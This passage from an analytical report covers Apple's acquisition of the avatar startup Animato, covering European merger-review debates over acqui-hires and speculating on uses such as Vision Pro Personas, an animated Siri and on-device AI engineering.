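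In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, said it was concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer, Inflection. It said the success of Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had brought a substantial increase in users within a short time. The ACM called for a call-in power so that it could examine such deals.

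The CMA investigated the same concern and found much less to worry about. In its assessment, Inflection had a very small share of British chatbot visits and had been unable to increase or sustain its user numbers materially. Pi stood out for its emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see that as a serious threat and could copy its features if customers came to value them. The CMA therefore cleared the deal. Although this outcome went against the ACM's fears, the disagreement supports its case for having the power to review such deals, because it took an investigation to find out how strong a competitor Inflection was.

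People can disagree in a similar way about the wider numbers. *Which mergers should the European Commission review under the Digital Markets Act?* (2022), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, counts 1,149 acquisitions by likely gatekeepers between 1987 and July 2022. The Commission reviewed 21 (less than 2%). Bruegel takes this as a sign that some harmful deals escaped review. But it also warns against reviewing too many, because reviews take up officials' time and delay harmless deals, and companies can wait up to 40 days to learn whether a review will follow. A startup that is running out of money may not survive a long delay.

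More reviews would not necessarily have led to many more prohibitions. Robertson studied nearly 100 national merger cases in digital and technology markets and found that authorities cleared 76% without conditions and prohibited 6%. These cases had met a threshold or otherwise attracted an authority's attention, so harmful deals may be even rarer among very small ones like Animato's. But Robertson argues that authorities may also miss harm because their methods are outdated. They tend to check whether two companies sell competing products, while a gatekeeper can strengthen its position by adding many small, different products that work best together.

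The end of Call Annie does not settle whether the deal was a "killer acquisition", in which a company buys a potential competitor to shut it down. Robertson cites research showing that large technology companies discontinued 60% of the products they acquired between 2015 and 2017, but adds that many of these deals are better described as "zombie acquisitions", because the buyer absorbs the innovation into its own products. Bruegel cautions that closure alone does not prove that the buyer wanted to stop competition. Facebook bought the group messaging service Beluga in 2011, and it closed within months because it duplicated parts of Facebook Messenger. Outsiders could not tell whether Facebook wanted to remove a competitor or use its work.

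For Animato, absorption is more plausible than elimination. A closer precedent is Apple's 2010 purchase of Siri, then an iPhone app with 250,000 downloads, which Apple built into its products as a free feature. Bruegel considers most acquisitions of this kind harmless or good for consumers. It is too early to say whether Animato's technology will reach users the same way.

### What the authorities did about acqui-hires in 2026

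In the EU, the main development for acqui-hires was the annual report of May 2026, which confirmed the case-by-case approach without setting out a general test. This was more cautious than the position Olivier Guersent took in 2025, when he was the Commission's most senior competition official. According to PYMNTS, he believed authorities should treat a company's workforce as an asset when they assess mergers. He also said that the Commission was encouraging countries with call-in powers to use them.

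The Commission also worked on new merger guidelines in 2026. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), one aim of the draft is to tighten the rules for acquisitions by dominant companies. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported in September that the Commission planned to finalise the guidelines by the end of the year. They explain how the Commission judges the effects of mergers it already has the power to review. They cannot change the thresholds or reverse the Illumina judgment, so review of a deal as small as Animato's would still depend on a national authority's call-in power.

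The US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department were already examining whether some acqui-hires by large technology companies broke competition law, according to PYMNTS. No decision from those inquiries is publicly known. Apple and Animato are both American, but the United States has no equivalent of Article 14 that would have required them to disclose a deal of this size.

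## May to December 2026: what Apple could use Animato's work for

Apple has not explained the deal, so outsiders have guessed at its purpose from what Animato made and what Apple sells. In May 2026 AppleInsider suggested that Apple wanted to improve its Personas, while Road to VR thought Apple might want AI-driven characters for headsets and future glasses. Based on reports about Apple's home devices, Animato's work might also be used to give Siri, Apple's voice assistant, a visible face. Or Apple may have been less interested in avatars than in engineers who can make neural networks run well on its chips.

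### The avatars Apple already had

Apple's simplest avatars are cartoons. An Animoji is a ready-made character, such as a fox, that copies the user's expressions. A Memoji is a cartoon person that users design themselves. The live versions need an iPhone or iPad with a Face ID camera, which measures depth as well as colour. Software turns the measurements into blendshape weights, which are numbers for how far each facial movement has gone. Apple's face-tracking software for app developers uses 52 weights. They represent movements rather than a particular face, so the same smile can animate a fox or a cartoon person.

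A Persona is harder to make, because it has to look like one real person to people who know that person well. Apple calls it an "authentic spatial representation", as MacRumors' *Apple Starts Improving Vision Pro Personas in visionOS 1.1 Beta* (2024) notes. Making and using one takes three steps:

1. The user takes off the headset and holds it up so that its cameras face them. Apple's spoken instructions tell them to turn their head right and left, tilt it up and down, smile with their mouth closed, smile with their teeth showing, raise their eyebrows and close their eyes.
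2. The headset builds a 3D likeness from the scan. This takes a matter of seconds, according to UploadVR.
3. During a call, the headset applies the wearer's facial movements to the likeness and draws it.

The scan captures the teeth during the wide smile and the sides of the face during the head turns, so the software has less to fill in than it would with a single portrait.

An Apple patent suggests how such a short scan could be enough. Apple World Today's *Apple granted patent for ‘Avatar Modeling and Generation’* quotes the patent's summary, which describes combining data from a large population with a small sample from one person. The method uses auto-encoders, networks that learn to compress a face into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. Training on many people teaches the network how faces vary and move, so a new user's scan only has to determine that person's numbers.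 Apple World Today links the patent to Animoji and Memoji, and Apple has not confirmed that Personas use it.

#### Reading a face from close up

The cameras in a headset sit close to the face and view it at a steep angle. Road to VR's *Vision Pro’s New Personas Are a Big Improvement* explains that the movements become harder to read as the angle gets sharper. Simple geometry shows why. If θ is the angle between the camera's view and a view from straight ahead, a downward movement of the lip appears shortened:

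apparent movement = actual movement × cos θ

If the lower lip drops 10 millimetres, a camera straight ahead records all 10, but the movement looks like 5 millimetres from 60 degrees and 1.7 from 80. Correcting for the angle also magnifies measurement errors, so a 1-millimetre error at 80 degrees puts the avatar's lip almost 6 millimetres out of place.

Training can make up for some of this. Researchers at Meta's Reality Labs built a headset with extra cameras that had a better view of the face. Their software learned to match each steep view with a clear one, and could then work out the face's movement from the steep view alone. Road to VR describes this as an option for headsets like the Vision Pro, but does not confirm that Apple uses it.

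#### Drawing the face

Apple confirmed to the technology site CNET that Personas use Gaussian splatting, according to Rubloff, in *Apple Confirms Personas use Gaussian Splatting*. The technique builds a face out of many soft, partly transparent blobs of colour in 3D space. To colour one pixel, the software goes through the blobs that cover it from front to back:

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

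Here c is a blob's colour and α is its opacity at that pixel, from 0 to 1. Suppose a wisp of hair with an opacity of 0.3 lies in front of skin with an opacity of 0.9. The hair supplies 30% of the pixel's colour and the skin 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The remaining 7% comes from whatever is behind the skin. Soft mixtures like this are hard to get from the solid triangles of an ordinary 3D model, which is why splatting is good at rendering hair and eyelashes.

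The blobs also have to move with the wearer's expression. Published research systems often attach them to a simple 3D face model, so the eyebrow's blobs move when the model's eyebrow does. How Apple handles this step is not public.

#### How Personas changed

The first Personas got a harsh reception in February 2024. Some people called them "cursed", according to UploadVR. Apple labelled the feature a beta and began improving it within days of the headset's launch, asking users to scan their faces again. A Persona was at first only a face in a small tile. Two months later Apple added spatial Personas, which place a caller's likeness in the room with the user, according to MacRumors' *Testing the New Apple Vision Pro Spatial Persona* (2024). Up to five people could take part.

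The biggest change came with visionOS 26, the 2025 version of the headset's operating system. Apple (2025) announced "all-new Personas" on 9 June, with a full side profile and more accurate hair, lashes and skin. Road to VR's reporter tried them and found that even stubble was visible. The cameras and the scanning procedure were the same as before, so the improvement came from software. The reporter could not tell whether Apple had also improved the motion tracking or whether a more detailed face made the same motion look better. Hands still looked ghostly.

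Personas have shown little sign of change since then. Apple's *About visionOS 26 Updates* lists only bug fixes and security updates for version 26.5, and the feature list in MacRumors' *visionOS 27* (2026) includes nothing about Personas. Apple therefore made its largest known improvement to Personas more than seven months before it notified the Commission about Animato.

### Who or what moves the face

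The proposed uses need different kinds of avatar. In a FaceTime call, the other person wants to see the caller's real reactions, and an invented smile would mislead them. Siri has no face to film, so software has to produce all of its avatar's movements.

| Possible use | What has to drive the face | Closest Animato product |
|---|---|---|
| Better Personas | The wearer's own movements | Animato Studio |
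| A character in a headset or glasses | Software | Call Annie |
| A face for Siri | Software | Call Annie |

Animato had made both kinds, so the type of avatar alone rules nothing out.

### Better Personas

Animato Studio worked under much easier conditions than a Persona does. A Mac's webcam has a clear view of the whole face, and the app only had to produce a flat picture. If Animato animated still portraits, as the size of the app suggests, little of its drawing code would help with a face that other people can see from the side. TrueMeeting, which made realistic avatars from face scans, was a closer match for Personas.

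Call Annie's software could be more useful here than Animato Studio's, even though Annie was AI-driven. When Road to VR's reporter held a hand in front of the headset, the Persona's mouth blurred because the cameras could no longer see the reporter's mouth. The microphone would still have picked up the reporter's voice, and software that works out mouth shapes from sound, as Annie's did, could use it to animate the Persona's mouth. The avatar would still be user-driven, since the voice belongs to the wearer.

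One way to combine the two is a weighted average for each facial movement:

w = a × w(camera) + (1 − a) × w(sound)

The value of a would depend on how well the cameras can see. With a clear view it might be 0.9, and with a hand over the mouth it would drop to 0. If the view is half blocked (a = 0.5), and the jaw is 20% open according to the cameras but 70% open according to the sound, the avatar's jaw would open 45%.

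This would matter more in a smaller headset. Road to VR points out that as headsets shrink towards the size of glasses, their cameras can no longer see the mouth. It describes one alternative, a 2017 prototype from MindMaze that used eight electrodes in the face pad to detect muscle activity. It matched a range of expressions but was much less precise than the Vision Pro. A microphone is cheaper than electrodes, and every headset already has one.

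Sound, however, does not reveal a silent smile or a raised eyebrow. Unlike Annie's software, a Persona also cannot look ahead at words that have not been spoken yet, so a Persona that needed 100 milliseconds of future sound would have to run 100 milliseconds late. Apple's own patent on personalised avatars also covers faces "driven by audio/visual input".

AppleInsider's suggestion is therefore possible, but more plausible for a future headset than for the current one. In its first impressions of visionOS 27, AppleInsider wrote that new Vision Pro hardware was years away.

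Animato Studio's technology would fit Memoji more naturally. The app turned Mac users into cartoon characters with an ordinary webcam, while Apple's live Memoji need a depth-sensing camera. Apple could use Animato's approach to bring live Memoji to Macs, but no reporter has described such a plan.

### A character for headsets or glasses

Road to VR based its suggestion on Call Annie, which it took as a sign that Animato was aiming at realistic AI avatars. visionOS 27 already has much of what such a character needs. MacRumors describes the new Siri on the headset as a 3D orb that users can place anywhere in the room and start a conversation with just by looking at it. Apple could keep these features and replace the orb with a talking figure.

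Annie's portrait would not work in a headset. Phone users always saw Annie from the front, but people wearing a headset can lean to one side or walk around a character, and each eye needs its own picture. The Vision Pro also refreshes its displays at least 90 times a second, which leaves about 11 milliseconds to draw both pictures. That is a third of the time an app has to draw a single picture in an ordinary video call.

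The network that turns sound into facial movements would carry over much better. A weight of 0.6 for "open the jaw" works as well for a 3D head as for a flat portrait. The expression also does not need to be updated 90 times a second, so Apple could calculate it 30 times a second and redraw the head more often as the viewer moves.

Apple added graphics tools in 2026 that would suit a character like this. Apple's *What's new in visionOS 27* describes how developers can now make virtual objects cast light on real surfaces and simulated clothing respond to movement. These tools are general, though, and just as useful for a game or a virtual showroom.

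Glasses are further off. In June 2026 Bloomberg expected Apple's first pair in late 2027, according to AppleInsider. The augmented-reality glasses that Road to VR referred to would come later still.

If Apple did have glasses in mind, the patent applications may be worth more to it than the code. A US patent normally expires 20 years after the application is filed, so one based on a 2024 application could still protect Apple in the early 2040s. Code for animating faces becomes outdated much faster. Call Annie's launch version was three years old when the deal became public, and other companies had moved on to generating whole bodies.

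### A face for Siri

The evidence that Apple planned a face for Siri is stronger than the evidence for either of the other uses. In August 2025, five months before Apple's notification, Bloomberg reported on two home devices, a smart display for 2026 and a tabletop robot for 2027. MacRumors' *Apple's Smart Home Hub and LLM Siri Coming in 2026* (2025) adds that both would run a new operating system and a new version of Siri.

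Mark Gurman, who covers Apple's unannounced products for Bloomberg, also wrote that Apple wanted to give Siri "a visual personality to make it feel lifelike". Apple World Today's *Apple plans a major revamp of Siri to go along with* quotes the passage, which says the project is called Bubbles and compares it to Clippy, the animated paper clip in 1990s Microsoft Office. Apple had tested Siri as a Memoji and as an animated version of the Finder logo, the smiling face on every Mac. Apple had not made a final decision on Siri's look, according to Engadget's *Apple's 'tabletop robot' companion rumored for 2027 launch*.

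Giving Siri a face would be close to what Call Annie did. Siri already recognises speech, composes an answer and reads it aloud, so only the face is missing. Apple says users of the new Siri can also choose a voice and adjust its expressivity and pace. Fixed animations would soon fall out of sync with a voice that users can speed up or slow down. Software that works from the sound itself, like Annie's, would adjust automatically.

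A Memoji version of Siri would need little new technology. Apple already has the cartoon heads and the blendshapes that move them. The blendshape weights currently come from a camera, so Apple would need a network that computes them from Siri's voice instead. Errors are also less noticeable on a cartoon, especially one as simple as the Finder logo, which has little more than two eyes and a mouth. Apple has enough engineers to build this without Animato, and it was testing designs before the deal.

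#### What Apple released instead

The new assistant, Siri AI, came out on 14 September 2026. It has no face, and on iPhones, iPads and Macs it appears as a greyscale, slightly metallic orb, according to Engadget's *Siri AI first look*.

Apple announced the home display, HomeView, on 13 October at $299. *Apple’s new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri* (Herrera, 2026) presents the assistant as central to the launch. HomeView has "faces" in the same sense as Apple’s watches. *HomeView review* (Snell, 2026) describes them as screens with clocks, photos, widgets and home controls. One shows animations of Snoopy, but the character doesn’t speak for Siri. *Apple Unveils HomeView* (Voorhees, 2026) describes people using Siri to get around the device, control apps and ask questions, without mentioning an animated character.

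The hardware is unlikely to be the reason HomeView lacks a character. Its A18 chip is four generations newer than the iPhone 12's, which could already draw Annie. HomeView also runs on mains power, so a moving face would not drain a battery. Apple either decided against a character or is keeping it for another device.

That other device could be the robot. The Decoder described the planned display in 2025 as a simpler version of the robot, without the moving arm or the conversational Siri. A face also makes more sense on a screen that can turn towards the person speaking. But in June 2026, according to AppleInsider, Bloomberg expected the robot in 2028, a year later than before.

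Gurman's reports on these devices have been broadly right but less reliable on details. In July 2026 he expected a roughly 7-inch square display between October and early 2027, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple to Launch New Siri AI Smart Home Devices This Fall* (2026), and HomeView fits that forecast. But HomeView has a conversational Siri, which the 2025 reports did not predict, and the new HomePod mini speaker costs $149 instead of the predicted $129. So Apple probably did test a character for Siri, but it may have dropped the idea by 2026, since an assistant's appearance is easy to change.

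### Engineers for Apple's chips

All of these uses depend on Apple having wanted avatars. It may simply have wanted to hire Rossi and the rest of the team, who had made demanding AI software run on a phone. Rossi had done similar work at Apple before founding Animato.

Apple needs these skills more in 2026 than it did when Rossi left, because even small devices now have to run parts of Siri AI. iPhone in Canada reported that the Apple TV and the HomePod mini couldn't run the new features without faster processors. More efficient software, unlike a new chip, also helps the devices people already own.

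Suppose Siri had an avatar whose network occupied the Neural Engine for 10 milliseconds of every 33-millisecond frame. The avatar would take 30% of the processor's time, while speech recognition and other parts of the assistant also needed it. If an engineer cut the 10 milliseconds to 4, the avatar would take only 12%. Even if Siri had no avatar, the same techniques would help with networks that translate speech or recognise objects.

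The licence and patent applications Apple took don't necessarily show that it wanted more than Animato's staff, although it would not need them just to hire people. Apple took almost the same package from Ascend.io, whose business was data automation, so the package may be Apple's usual one for such deals. A licence also protects the engineers and Apple from claims over Animato's trade secrets, even if Apple never uses the code.

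Several developments would favour this explanation:

- Animato's former staff turn up in the teams that build Apple's machine learning software, not in those responsible for FaceTime, Vision Pro or Siri's appearance.
- Rossi's next patents at Apple concern memory, compilers or scheduling work between processors. Patents on lip movement or facial expression would point the other way.
- Apple abandons Animato's patent applications when an examiner raises objections, instead of paying lawyers to argue for them.
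- The robot arrives without a talking face, and Personas continue to rely on cameras.

No evidence of the first three kinds is public yet. For now, this explanation has the advantage that it fits Rossi's career and does not depend on any unannounced product. One of the others could also be true, because the people who make a network small enough for a phone often also build the feature that uses it.

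### Could Animato's work already be in a product?

Apple's newsroom gives the dates of the main releases after the deal became public:

- 14 September 2026: Siri AI and the yearly updates to Apple's operating systems
- 13 October: the announcement of HomeView
- 26 October: Siri AI in more languages
- 13 November: HomeView goes on sale

Apple released no glasses in this period. Nothing on the list can be traced to Animato, and the timing makes a large contribution unlikely. Apple showed visionOS 27 in June, less than five months after the notification, so engineers who joined in the spring would have arrived after most of its features were settled. According to Lawler's *Apple's Screen-Equipped HomePod Delayed to Fall 2026 for Siri AI Integration*, Apple had reportedly planned to launch HomeView in 2025 and then in spring 2026, before deciding to wait for the new Siri, so the device and much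 of its software must have existed before the Animato deal.

Former Animato engineers could have made smaller contributions that only their colleagues would notice, such as making Siri's speech recognition 10% faster by September. Apple has no general duty to name the private companies whose code it licenses, so it might never credit Animato even for a feature built directly on Call Annie's software. If Animato's former staff joined Apple, the operating systems due in 2027 will be the first they could have worked on from the beginning.
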